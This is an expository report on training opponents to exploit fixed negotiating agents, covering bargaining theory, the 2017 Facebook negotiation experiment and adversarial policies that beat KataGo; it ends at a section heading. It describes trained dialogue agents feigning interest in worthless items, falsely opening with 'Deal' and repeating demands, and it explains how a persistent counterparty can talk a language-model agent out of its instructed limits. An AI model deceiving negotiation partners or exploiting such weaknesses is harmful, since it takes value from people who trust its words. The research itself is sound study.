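# Counterparties trained to exploit fixed negotiating agents

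## Fixed negotiating agents and what it means to exploit them

A negotiating agent is a computer program that bargains on behalf of a person or a firm. It makes offers, responds to the other side's offers and decides when to accept. Many of the agents that researchers now study are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, with written instructions about what to buy or sell and on what terms. Such an agent usually follows the same rules from one negotiation to the next, so the other party can bargain with it hundreds of times, keep whatever works, and end up with tactics that beat this agent, whether or not they would beat anyone else.

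The idea has precedents. In 2017, a dialogue model trained against a frozen partner learned to feign interest in items that had no value to it. Since then, trained opponents have beaten Go programs that are stronger than the best humans in ordinary play. In this report, the *target agent* is the agent under attack, and an *optimized counterparty* is an opponent that has been improved against it through search or training.

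An optimized counterparty that gets a good price may have exploited the target, or it may just have bargained well. Telling which requires some bargaining theory and a way of measuring weakness that comes mostly from research on poker and Go.

### Bargaining over a price

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) defines a bargaining situation as one in which the players have a common interest in co-operating but conflicting interests over exactly how. A sale is the simplest case. Suppose a seller would rather keep a used bicycle than sell it for less than 40, and a buyer would pay up to 80. These are their *reservation prices*, the worst price each can accept without being worse off than with no deal. At any price p in between, both gain. The seller's *surplus* is p − 40 and the buyer's is 80 − p, which always add up to 40. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) use the same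 formulas in *Profit is the Red Team* for the trading game in which they attack language models. If the parties fail to agree, each gets zero surplus.

Zero is a simplification, since people who walk away from one deal often have another. *Outside Options* (Muthoo, 2009) gives the example of an academic economist who bargains over a wage with one university while holding a fixed offer from another. A party's *outside option* is what it gets by walking away, and a better one changes its reservation price. If a second buyer offers 55 for the bicycle, the seller's reservation price rises from 40 to 55, and only 25 remains to divide with the first buyer.

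Usually neither side knows the other's reservation price, and each has a reason to misstate its own. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language models that haggle with each other, cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 proof that when both sides have private information, no set of rules can in general guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens if participation is voluntary and neither side gains by lying. Some worthwhile trades will fail even between flawless bargainers, so a lost sale doesn't prove that either side made a mistake.

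Full information would not settle the price either. Suppose both parties know that the range runs from 40 to 80. At any price inside it, at least one of them would have conceded more rather than lose the deal, and the other knows it. Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "there is no resting place." Each side has to guess what the other will accept, unless it has already found out by experiment.

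### What makes an agent fixed

A language-model negotiator is fixed when its weights (the numbers that training produced) and instructions don't change and it carries no memory from one session to the next. Two negotiations with the same fixed agent can still go quite differently, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and reacts to what the other side writes. But the agent's *policy*, the rule that gives the probabilities of its next move given the conversation so far, stays the same.

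Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) state in *Approximate Exploitability* that, for games in general, fixing one player's policy turns the game into a single-agent environment for the other player. The target's replies become part of that environment, like friction for a robot learning to walk. Ordinary *reinforcement learning*, which makes behaviour more likely when it led to a higher numerical reward, therefore applies without change. In a negotiation, the reward is the surplus.

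Learning against a fixed agent is much easier than learning against one that is also learning. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a game in which each player picks a number and the payoff depends on the product of the two. When both players keep adjusting in whatever direction currently helps them, they circle the equilibrium without ever settling there, because each time one player's number changes sign, the other has to relearn its response. A counterparty training against a fixed agent avoids this problem because a strategy that worked before still works.

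Because the agent has no memory, a counterparty's failed attempts also don't make its later ones less likely to work. A car dealer who had heard forty hard-luck stories from one customer in a week would not listen to another, but an agent without memory treats each story as the first. Adding memory only partly solves this, because the way the agent uses its memory is itself a rule. If that rule stays constant, a counterparty can learn it too, although this takes more time and resources.

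### Best response and exploitability

Write U(π, σ) for what the counterparty earns on average when it plays policy π and the target plays policy σ. A *best response* to σ is the policy that makes this average as large as possible:

BR(σ) = argmax over π of U(π, σ)

Wang and colleagues write their attacker's aim in just this form, with profit per negotiation as U.

To say how *exploitable* the target is, one needs a second number to compare with. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, theory supplies it. Such a game has a *value*, v*, the average result that a player can secure with optimal play no matter what the opponent does. Then

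exploitability(σ) = U(BR(σ), σ) − v*

where v* is the value from the counterparty's seat. The difference is zero if the target plays optimally and positive otherwise. Take rock-paper-scissors at a stake of 1, a game whose value is 0. A player who shows rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses to an opponent who always shows paper. That opponent wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, so the exploitability is 1/4 per round. (For a pair of policies, Timbers and colleagues add up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, and divide by the number of players.)

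Optimal play in this sense is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no player can gain by switching alone.

### Why measurements give only a lower bound

Calculating exact exploitability can require going through every position the game can reach. Researchers have done this for limit hold'em, the poker variant with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10^14 decision points. It is infeasible for no-limit hold'em, which has around 10^160, and for Go, which has about 10^170. Free-form negotiation in natural language is hardly smaller, so the calculation is infeasible there too.

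One can still train an opponent and measure how much it wins. The true best response earns at least as much as this approximate one, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability. A large result proves that the target is weak, but a small one may mean either that the target is sound or that the attacker is poor.

Timbers and colleagues built a general attacker of this kind. At each decision, it samples hidden information, such as the opponent's cards, using the probabilities implied by the opponent's known policy. It then simulates continuations, or *rollouts*, in which the opponent follows that policy, and a neural network estimates how good the resulting positions are. The method needs access to the target's policy. If direct access is slow or impossible, it can use a model that imitates the target instead. This may weaken the attack, but whatever the attacker wins against the real target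 is still a lower bound on the target's exploitability.

In games small enough to compute the true best response exactly, such an attacker usually gets close to it. Against opponents that move at random, it earned at least 95% of the maximum in most games, and against rough approximations of equilibrium play it earned between 94.9% and 99.9%. In a miniature form of poker, a player that always folds and a player produced by briefly running an equilibrium-finding program have almost the same exploitability, 1 and 1.01, but the second was much harder for the attacker to learn to beat. Exploitability therefore doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find, which matters to anyone who has to search for it.

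The large test was in Go, where Timbers and colleagues trained two agents by the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by *self-play*, or playing against copies of itself. One agent was the standard version. The other was a variant that learned who is ahead in a different way, and it was stronger, winning about 77% of the games between them. The trained attacker won roughly 20% of its games against the standard agent and 40% against the variant. Timbers and colleagues concluded that the stronger agent was more exploitable.

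The attacker's 20% win rate is weak evidence that the standard agent is robust. A plain copy of the standard agent would win half its games against it, and the variant won 77%, so the attacker did worse than opponents that were already available. A change in training raised the attacker's win rate to around 90%. It first played an AlphaZero agent that ran a single simulation per move, then one that ran 10, then 50, and so on up to the full 800.

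Poker researchers had found the same problem earlier with a method that needs less computation. Lisý and Bowling (2016) introduced *local best response* in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. After each bet, it uses the target's known strategy to work out how likely the target is to hold each of the 1,326 possible private hands. It then picks the action with the best expected payoff, assuming that nobody will bet again in that hand. Despite this crude assumption, every leading program tested lost more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand to it (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), while a player who folds every hand loses 750. Yet the programs had looked strong when playing each other, with the top three in the 2016 competition finishing within 24 thousandths of one another.

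The tool was also unreliable. Against Slumbot, one of those programs, the bound was 763 when local best response could bet from the first round and 3,763 when it had to wait until the third. Against another program, it lost 536 per hand under restricted bet sizes, although an exact best response under the same restriction would have won 90. According to *DeepStack* (2017), the paper on the poker program of that name, local best response lost to DeepStack by more than 350 under a variety of settings. The paper does not settle whether DeepStack was much less exploitable than its predecessors or whether finding its weaknesses takes an attacker that looks further ahead.

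### Why a bargain is harder to score than a game of Go

In Go, one player wins, and a fair benchmark is easy to name. A negotiation is not zero-sum, since both sides lose if the deal falls through, and it has no single value to use as v*.

To see why, suppose the buyer of the bicycle makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the seller's policy is to accept 65 or more and refuse anything less, the buyer does best to offer exactly 65. If the buyer offers 65, the seller does best to accept. These two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works for any other price between 40 and 80, so equilibrium play is compatible with almost any division of the surplus, and there is no single equilibrium payoff to subtract.

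Martin and Sandholm define exploitability for general games as the sum, over all players, of the most that each could gain by switching policy alone, and they apply it to games with continuous choices such as amounts of money. This definition works well for finding equilibria, but it gives a strange result here. Suppose the seller accepts anything above 40 and the buyer offers 41. If offers must be whole numbers, the buyer cannot do better. Neither can the seller, who gets 1 by accepting and 0 by refusing. Exploitability is therefore zero, even though the buyer has taken 39 of the 40 in surplus.

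Once 41 is the final offer, accepting it is sensible. An agent can therefore reason correctly at every step and still give up nearly the whole surplus to any opponent that has worked out how it reasons.

So researchers have to choose a benchmark, and there are three in reach.

The most common comparison is with the same opponent before optimization. Wang and colleagues let an opponent bargain with the frozen target, improve the opponent by search, and let it bargain again. Since the target has not changed, any rise in the opponent's profit comes from the search. The comparison doesn't show whether the target ended up badly off. If the untrained buyer paid 75 for the bicycle and the trained one pays 60, the gain is 15, but the seller still has half the surplus. The comparison also makes any optimized opponent look strong if the untrained one was weak.

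An even split is the natural yardstick for that. For the bicycle it means a price of 60. John Nash's theory of bargaining gives the same price, because it picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two surpluses, (p − 40)(80 − p). But an even split is more a convention than a prediction. A seller who needs cash tonight will get less than half from an ordinary buyer, and that doesn't mean the buyer has found a flaw in the seller. Using the yardstick also requires knowing both reservation prices. Experimenters know them because they set them, but real negotiators mostly don't.

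The outside option is the strictest and clearest benchmark. Suppose the seller lets the bicycle go for 35 when it could have refused at no cost and been 5 better off. Neither patience nor fairness justifies that sale. Wang and colleagues call such outcomes "direct evidence of exploitability", which is right if the same target does not also sell at 35 to untrained buyers. If it does, it is simply a poor negotiator. But the benchmark misses many bad deals, since a seller driven down to 41 still passes.

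### A seller that concedes on schedule

The seller could also be a program that follows a fixed price schedule. It asks 80 in the first round, lowers its price by 5 in each later round until it reaches 45, and then stays there. Nothing the buyer writes changes the schedule, so the buyer only has to decide how long to wait.

| Rounds waited | Price | Buyer's gain if delay is free | Buyer's gain if each round costs a fifth |
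|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 75 | 5 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 70 | 10 | 6.40 |
| 3 | 65 | 15 | 7.68 |
| 4 | 60 | 20 | 8.19 |
| 5 | 55 | 25 | 8.19 |
| 6 | 50 | 30 | 7.86 |
| 7 | 45 | 35 | 7.34 |

If the buyer loses nothing by waiting, its best response is to wait seven rounds and buy at 45. The buyer then gets 35 of the 40 in surplus and the seller gets 5. The buyer can find this strategy without knowing the timetable, by trying each length of wait a few times, recording the results and keeping the best. Training does the same thing with many more possibilities. The outside-option benchmark would not flag this outcome, since 45 is still above the seller's cost.

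How much a buyer can exploit a fixed agent depends on the situation as well as on the agent. In the last column, each round of waiting shrinks the buyer's gain by a fifth, for example because the season is ending or because the negotiation itself costs money. One more round after k rounds multiplies the discount factor by 0.8 and the price advantage by (k + 1)/k. These effects cancel when k is 4, so the buyer does equally well by stopping after four rounds, at a price of 60, or after five, at a price of 55. Its discounted gain is 8.19 either way, the highest it can get. The seller is just as predictable as before, but it now keeps half the surplus or a little less.

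Costs of this kind are substantial in practice. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining under private information, language models reached agreement in 98.9% of cases and realized 95.4% of the available surplus. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers. After accounting for the cost of delay, the models' share of the surplus fell to 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for the rational benchmark.

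A firm might deploy a seller with a fixed concession schedule without meaning to. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) fitted mathematical curves to the concessions of several small OpenAI models and found that one of them, GPT-4.1-mini, rarely adapted to the scenario and mostly followed one basic strategy. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that their language-model negotiators could work out what the other side valued, but the final deals depended heavily on the opening *anchors*, the first numbers that anyone named, and much less on what the parties cared about. A counterparty that learns from results alone can exploit this without a theory of anchoring, by learning which opening numbers lead to better deals.

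### When being fixed is a strength

A seller that asks 70 and never moves is, if anything, easier to study than the conceding seller. From studying it, the buyer learns to pay 70 at once, which earns it 10, while waiting one round at the same rate of loss would leave it 8. The seller collects the other 30 of the 40, even though the buyer knows its policy perfectly and responds to it as well as possible.

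Schelling built a theory of bargaining on the idea that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In the essay, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 wants to pay no more than $16,000. Stating that limit would not convince the seller, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would then leave the buyer worse off than not buying, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling adds that a bargaining agent can serve the same purpose as the bet if its instructions are difficult or impossible to change and the other side can see that they are. A negotiating program with frozen instructions comes very close to that description.

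The commitment works only if the other side knows about it. A one-time buyer may mistake the stubborn seller's 70 for an opening offer, haggle, and leave without a deal. A counterparty optimized against this seller has offered 65 and 60 many times in training and been refused, so it has learned to pay 70. The same training would teach it to exploit a seller that makes concessions.

Firmness can also lose sales. If the buyer has committed to pay at most 60 and the seller to accept no less than 70, there is no sale and 40 of surplus is lost. Schelling saw this danger in commitments on both sides. A firm seller can also lose sales when it doesn't know how much the buyer values the item. Suppose half of all buyers value the bicycle at 80 and the other half at 65. A seller that insists on 70 earns 30 from the first group and nothing from the second, or 15 on average. A seller that insists on 60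 sells to everybody and earns 20 each time, so it makes more money even though neither seller can be talked down.

All of this assumes that the seller really cannot back down. Schelling also describes how to argue an opponent out of a commitment, by persuading it that it was never bound or that it has misread what it was bound to. A bet with a third party is fairly safe from such arguments, but a floor price that exists only as a sentence in a language model's instructions may not be, because the model has to interpret the sentence again in every negotiation while the other side supplies reasons for an exception. Such an agent has a fixed policy but no commitment, and a counterparty with enough attempts can look for an argument that works.

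## The 2017 experiment: learning to negotiate against a frozen dialogue model

In 2017, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech wanted a program that could negotiate with people in ordinary English. It needed a practice partner for thousands of conversations, so they used a neural network that imitated human negotiators and kept it frozen while a second network learned to score points against it. This made the second network an optimized counterparty, although the researchers didn't intend to attack anything. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reports that the strongest system built this way scored about twice as many points as the frozen network, but only slightly more than the people it negotiated with.

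### Books, hats and balls

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls, and have to agree on who gets what. Each has private, randomly drawn values for the items, and the whole pool is always worth 10 points to each player. Every item is worth something to at least one of them and some items are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. After ten turns a player may end the talks without a deal, which gives both 0. If they reach a deal, each separately enters the division they believe they agreed on, and both get 0 if the entries don't match.

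The total surplus here depends on the deal, unlike in the bicycle sale. If one player cares mostly about hats and the other mostly about books, a good trade gives both high scores. A player can score more by finding a better trade or by taking a bigger share, and the results below do not separate the two.

To get examples of human bargaining, Lewis and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They paid 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximum score. The workers produced 5,808 dialogues across 2,236 scenarios, and the researchers held back 252 of the scenarios for testing. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each. About 80% ended in agreement, and the average score was 6.0.

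The researchers turned each dialogue into two training examples, one from each player's side. They then trained a recurrent neural network, which processes text one word at a time, to predict the next word given that player's item values. The network learned to predict both players' words, so it could later simulate whole conversations. Another part of the network predicted the final division of the items from the finished dialogue.

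This imitation model wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. *Deal of No Deal?*, Lewis's slides for a talk on the project, gives the example of a partner who says they will take everything and gets the reply "Sounds good to me!" One likely reason is that there are few ways to accept an offer but many ways to make a new one. Even if people often respond with a counter-offer, each particular counter-offer is rare, so a short acceptance can be the most likely single reply.

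### Training against the frozen model

Training began with two copies of the imitation model. Agent B, the target agent, stayed frozen. Agent A learned from its conversations with B.

In each practice conversation, the two agents received the same items with different values. A wrote a message by sampling one word at a time from its probabilities, B replied in the same way, and they took turns until one signalled the end. Each agent then entered a division of the items. A's reward was its own score, or 0 if the two divisions differed. The REINFORCE algorithm then adjusted A's weights, making the words A had used more likely after a good score and less likely after a bad one.

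For a word at position t in a dialogue of length T, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on

R = γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

where r is A's score, μ is its running average score so far, and γ is 0.95. Suppose A has been averaging 5.5 and now scores 8. Its last word gets a weight of 2.5, and a word 20 positions earlier gets 2.5 × 0.95^20, or about 0.9. A score of 3 would push the same words down by the same amounts. B's score does not appear in the formula, and neither does the truth of anything A wrote.

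After every four reinforcement learning updates, the researchers made one supervised update, in which A went back to predicting human dialogues. The reinforcement learning used 4,086 simulated conversations in total, fewer than the number of human dialogues in the dataset.

The researchers froze B because updating both agents led them away from human language. Lewis's slides show messages such as "i can i i everything else" and "balls have zero to me to me to me". The reward depended only on the deal, so two agents learning together could change what a phrase meant. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that saying a word five times might come to mean wanting five copies of an item. In summer 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm. Lewis told Snopes there had been "no panic" and that the team had only stopped those runs and changed the set-up, because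 they wanted bots that could talk to people.

Freezing B, which was trained only on human English, kept the two models from inventing a new code together. A still had some incentive to leave English, because a frozen network can respond badly to strings it wasn't trained on. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017), a follow-up on the same task, found that reinforcement learning could produce high rewards through uninterpretable sequences of words that were absent from the partner's training data. The supervised updates guarded against this by pulling A back towards sentences a person might write, but this also limited the weaknesses in B that A could learn to exploit.

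### Looking ahead with rollouts

The other way of improving the imitation model, which Lewis and colleagues called *dialogue rollouts*, changed how it chose messages without changing its weights. Before each turn, the agent sampled 10 candidate messages. For each one, it simulated the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides' words itself, and calculated its final score. It gave less weight to endings where the final division was uncertain, because a mismatch is worth 0 points. It then sent the candidate with the highest average score.

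Lewis's slides illustrate the method with a partner who offers the agent one book and keeps the rest. Accepting is worth 2 points, but the agent could instead demand all three hats. In one simulated continuation of that demand, the partner gives in and the agent gets 9 points. In another, the partner offers two hats and the agent gets 6. The average is 7.5, so the agent makes the demand. A model that only writes likely replies might well have accepted the book.

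Rollouts depend on how well the simulated partner predicts the real one. When an agent with rollouts but no reinforcement learning faced the frozen imitation model, it simulated its opponent with the same network, but did not have access to the opponent's item values. With a human partner, the agent planned against an imitation of people that conceded more readily than people do.

### Scores against the model and against people

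Lewis and colleagues tested four systems on held-out scenarios: the imitation model alone, with reinforcement learning, with rollouts, and with both. Each system negotiated with the frozen imitation model and with Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers told the workers that their partners were human, and few seemed to realize this was false. Each pair of scores below lists the system's own score first.

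| System | Score against frozen model | Agreement | Score against people | Agreement | Score against people, agreed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 to 7.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 to 7.5 |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 to 7.4 |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 to 7.1 |

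Against the frozen model, the system with both methods scored 2.9 points more than the plain imitation model had. The frozen model's score fell by only 1.3, from 5.5 to 4.2, so its losses account for less than half of the gain. The rest came from reaching more agreements and from giving items to the side that valued them more.

Reinforcement learning alone raised the system's score by 1.7 points and lowered the frozen model's by 1.3, so most of its gain was a transfer. Rollouts alone raised the system's score by 1.9 points and lowered the frozen model's by only 0.4. The 1.3 points that the frozen model lost to reinforcement learning are a better measure of how exploitable it was than the headline score of 8.3 to 4.2.

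Against people, the same system averaged 4.6 points to their 4.2. It averaged a high 8.0 in the deals it closed, but nearly 43% of its negotiations ended with nothing for either side. The plain imitation model, which people beat comfortably, averaged 4.7. The difference between 4.6 and 4.7 is too small to mean much, but the large gain against the frozen model had clearly disappeared. The system with reinforcement learning alone did worse, at 4.3. Only the system that used rollouts without reinforcement learning scored higher than the imitation model, at 5.2.

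Lewis and colleagues describe their trained agents as outperforming the imitation model in negotiations with people. The agents did improve their margin over the human partner, from 1.1 points behind to 0.4 ahead, and they did better in the deals they closed. But their average score overall, which the training was supposed to increase, did not improve. Facebook announced that its best agent "matched" human negotiators, because it got the better deal about as often as the worse one. However, two people negotiating with each other averaged 6.0 points each. An agent can stay level with its partners by lowering their scores, and people who faced the strongest system scored 1.6 points less than those who faced the imitation model.

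### The repeated demand

Much of the difference between the two kinds of opponent came from the tendency of agents trained or programmed to maximize their score to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. Lewis and colleagues found that this worked better on the imitation model than on people. The strongest system's conversations with people averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model's. In one dialogue from Lewis's slides, an agent writes "I will take the balls and hat" four times. Its partner asks whether it is reading the messages, and the talks end with "No deal".

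People who walked away accepted 0 points, less than almost any deal would have given them, rather than give in to a partner who would not compromise. If the test paid the way the data collection did, a worker could lose at most a 5-cent bonus by refusing. Mechanical Turk workers might tolerate more stubbornness if more money were at stake.

A human partner's patience runs out, and each repeated demand makes a walkout more likely, but the frozen model had little or no such limit. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a later attempt at better training on the same task, traces this to the data. About 80% of the human dialogues end in agreement, so a model that imitates them tends to agree however bad the deal is. A rough calculation suggests why repetition then works. If the model accepts a bad offer with probability 0.3 each time, one request succeeds 30% of the time,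 but five in a row succeed with probability 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. The real probabilities depend on the conversation so far.

Yarats and Lewis later called this an "extortion tactic" and counted it in dialogues between models. An agent trained much as in the original experiment repeated a message word for word in 12% of its dialogues. When reinforcement learning could change only what the agent proposed, not how it worded the proposal, the figure was 1%. Neither number includes rephrased demands, so both probably understate how often agents used the tactic.

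The strongest system would also open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then propose something different, which frustrated its human partners. In the human dialogues, messages that begin this way usually come at the end, and partners rarely keep bargaining after them. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned this pattern and that its planning and training therefore favoured attaching the phrase to a new offer.

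### Feigned interest

The researchers also found many cases in which an agent showed interest in an item worth nothing to it and later "compromised" by giving the item up. In their example dialogue, the pool contains four books, two hats and a ball. The agent values each hat at 5 and everything else at 0. Its human partner values each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2.

The agent opens by offering the ball in return for everything else, and the person refuses. The agent then says it needs the hats and the person can have the rest, and the person accepts.

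| Division | Agent's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's opening: the person gets only the ball | 10 | 2 |
| Final deal: the person gets the books and the ball | 10 | 6 |
| Alternative: as in the final deal, but one hat each | 5 | 8 |

Giving up the books triples the person's score and leaves the agent's unchanged. It looks like a concession only because the agent had asked for the books earlier. If the agent had said at the start that it cared only about the hats, it would have had nothing to give up in exchange for them. The person could then have held out for one hat, which would have halved the agent's score.

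This person did not necessarily do badly, though. The final deal is also the better one under Nash's bargaining theory, since 10 × 6 is more than 5 × 8. The example shows how the tactic could work, but not that it took anything from this partner.

Feigning interest works only if the listener treats a request as information about what the speaker values. Facebook's announcement describes this inference: "you say you want the ball, so you must value it highly". According to Lewis and colleagues, the people in the dataset were generally honest, so the inference was usually right in the frozen model's training dialogues, which gave it little basis for learning any other response. A counterparty that asks for books it doesn't value can therefore get something in return for giving them up, and REINFORCE then makes such requests more likely. Rollouts can also find the tactic. A deceptive message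 is unlikely under a model of honest speakers, but if it is among the 10 candidates, it is chosen whenever it has the highest expected score.

Lewis and colleagues write that their agents "have learnt to deceive without any explicit human design", and add that deceit requires forming hypotheses about what the other side believes. Their training method does not require such hypotheses, since it only has to make words more likely when high scores follow them. Batra made a similar point about press coverage of the bots' private language. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports his view that people tend to see intentions in things that have "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations". The same caution applies to the word "deceive", although the effect on the negotiating partner is the same whether or not the agent intends it.

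It is harder to say how common the tactic was, because Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases but no rate, and they don't compare the trained agents with the plain imitation model. An imitation model may ask for a worthless item by mistake and later give it up for no particular reason, which would look just like feigned interest in a transcript. People also use related tactics. *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997) reports a laboratory simulation in which participants misrepresented their interests in 28% of negotiations, pretending to disagree on an issue where both sides wanted the same outcome. Even a mostly honest set of human dialogues may contain some examples of this, so the training may have amplified a human habit rather than produced a new one. Researchers began to measure deception by trained negotiators only in later experiments.

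## How adversarial policies defeat superhuman Go programs

The dialogue agent that Facebook's researchers trained in 2017 had to keep writing like a person, which limited the weaknesses it could exploit in its frozen partner. Later attackers in simulated sports and Go had no such limit, and learned to beat one particular opponent by playing in ways that would lose to almost anyone else. Researchers call such an attacker an *adversarial policy*. The best-studied examples defeat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human in ordinary play.

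### A blocker that never stands up

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play to compete at simple sports. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on who won. The new blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

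The attacker could observe the runner's actions but not its weights. It trained for about eight hours on four processor cores, using less than 3% as many time steps as the runner's training had.

To find out why the posture worked, the researchers gave the runner a false view in which the blocker always stood in its usual starting position. With this view, the runner won 99% of its games against the contorted blocker but lost 78% against the ordinary one, up from 47%. The contorted blocker had therefore been winning because of what the runner saw. Strange behavior alone wasn't enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

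The method did not work everywhere. In simulated sumo, where falling over loses the bout, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against two other targets the attacker did worse than ordinary opponents. The attacker also did poorly when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies with fewer joints, because it had fewer ways to change what the target observed.

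Retraining the runner against the contorted blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. The new blocker also lay on the ground, but unlike the first, it tripped the runner.

These robots were clumsy by human standards, so their weaknesses might only have shown that they were poorly trained. Go allowed a harder test.

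### Training an attacker against KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, created by the programmer David Wu, uses a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search then tries the suggested moves and uses the network to assess the resulting positions. The number of positions it examines before each move is called its *visits*. Without search, the 2022 version was about as strong as a top-100 European player, but at 4,096 visits it was much stronger than the best humans.

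Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, gave their attacker the same access as anyone who can run a copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it could not see the weights, and KataGo did not change in response. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers also tracked how much compute the attack used, because beating KataGo by training a better Go program for longer would not show a flaw in KataGo.

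KataGo learns by playing against itself, while the attacker learned by playing against the frozen KataGo. The attacker trained only on its own moves in those games, so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues call this training method *victim-play*.

They also changed how the attacker searched. A normal Go program looks ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves the way it does, which is reasonable in self-play but wrong here. The attacker's search chose moves to explore in the usual way at its own turns, but at KataGo's turns it queried KataGo's network and drew a move from the probabilities it returned. The Facebook agent's rollouts had used an imitation of its human partners, while this attacker's search used part of the target itself.

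The simulation was still imperfect because it assumed KataGo played directly from its network, without searching. A more exact version ran KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's simulated turns. This multiplied the computation required by KataGo's search budget, so the researchers used it sparingly.

The attacker's network started from random weights, partly because it wasn't allowed to use KataGo's and partly because this made it more likely to find a strategy other than playing Go well. But a random player loses every game to KataGo, so its reward never changes and it can't learn from the reward alone. The attacker could still learn from games it lost because it also practised predicting other facts about each game, such as which player would end up owning each point. It also started against weak opponents, using versions that KataGo's developers have published from throughout its training,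 and moved on to a later version whenever it was winning often enough. Once it reached the latest one, the researchers increased KataGo's visits in steps.

### The passing exploit

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against the latest KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones could not have avoided capture and remove them before counting. The computer rules that KataGo trained under leave every stone in place and count an empty area for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was dominant. KataGo passed without capturing the scattered stones, the attacker passed too, and most of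 KataGo's territory did not count because it touched those stones.

The pass was a losing move under the rules KataGo had learned and was playing by, though a Go player might call this a technicality.

Even slight changes in the target affected the attacker's win rate. The attacker had trained only against KataGo without search, and its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo examined eight positions per move. The win rate was 88% when the attacker simulated KataGo's search exactly.

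Wang, Gleave and colleagues then wrote a patch that allows KataGo to pass only when every legal move it has left lies inside territory it cannot lose. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, which was about as strong as before in ordinary play.

### The cyclic exploit

The researchers then repeated the training against the patched KataGo, and the new attacker found a different weakness. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program when that program played without search, and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. It also won 97.3% of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, so the patch had not created the weakness.

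The attacker places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, which amateurs manage almost every time. But its network rates the ring as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the whole ring and wins the game. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

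In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives a likely reason. A group's survival depends on whether the empty points it encloses, called eyes, are real or false. A rule of thumb classes an eye as false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. The rule usually works but fails for groups that loop back on themselves. Such groups are rare in KataGo's training games, so the network extrapolates to them from ordinary groups and gets them wrong.

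More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won most games. It won 82% of 50 games against the unpatched program at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million. With so few games, the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so few people could use this as a defence even if it worked. Search probably helps so little because KataGo uses the same network to assess the positions it reaches, and the network makes the same mistake about the ring there.

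This attack took far more computing than the first. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated that it took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and a later estimate was 10%.

### Beating KataGo and losing to amateurs

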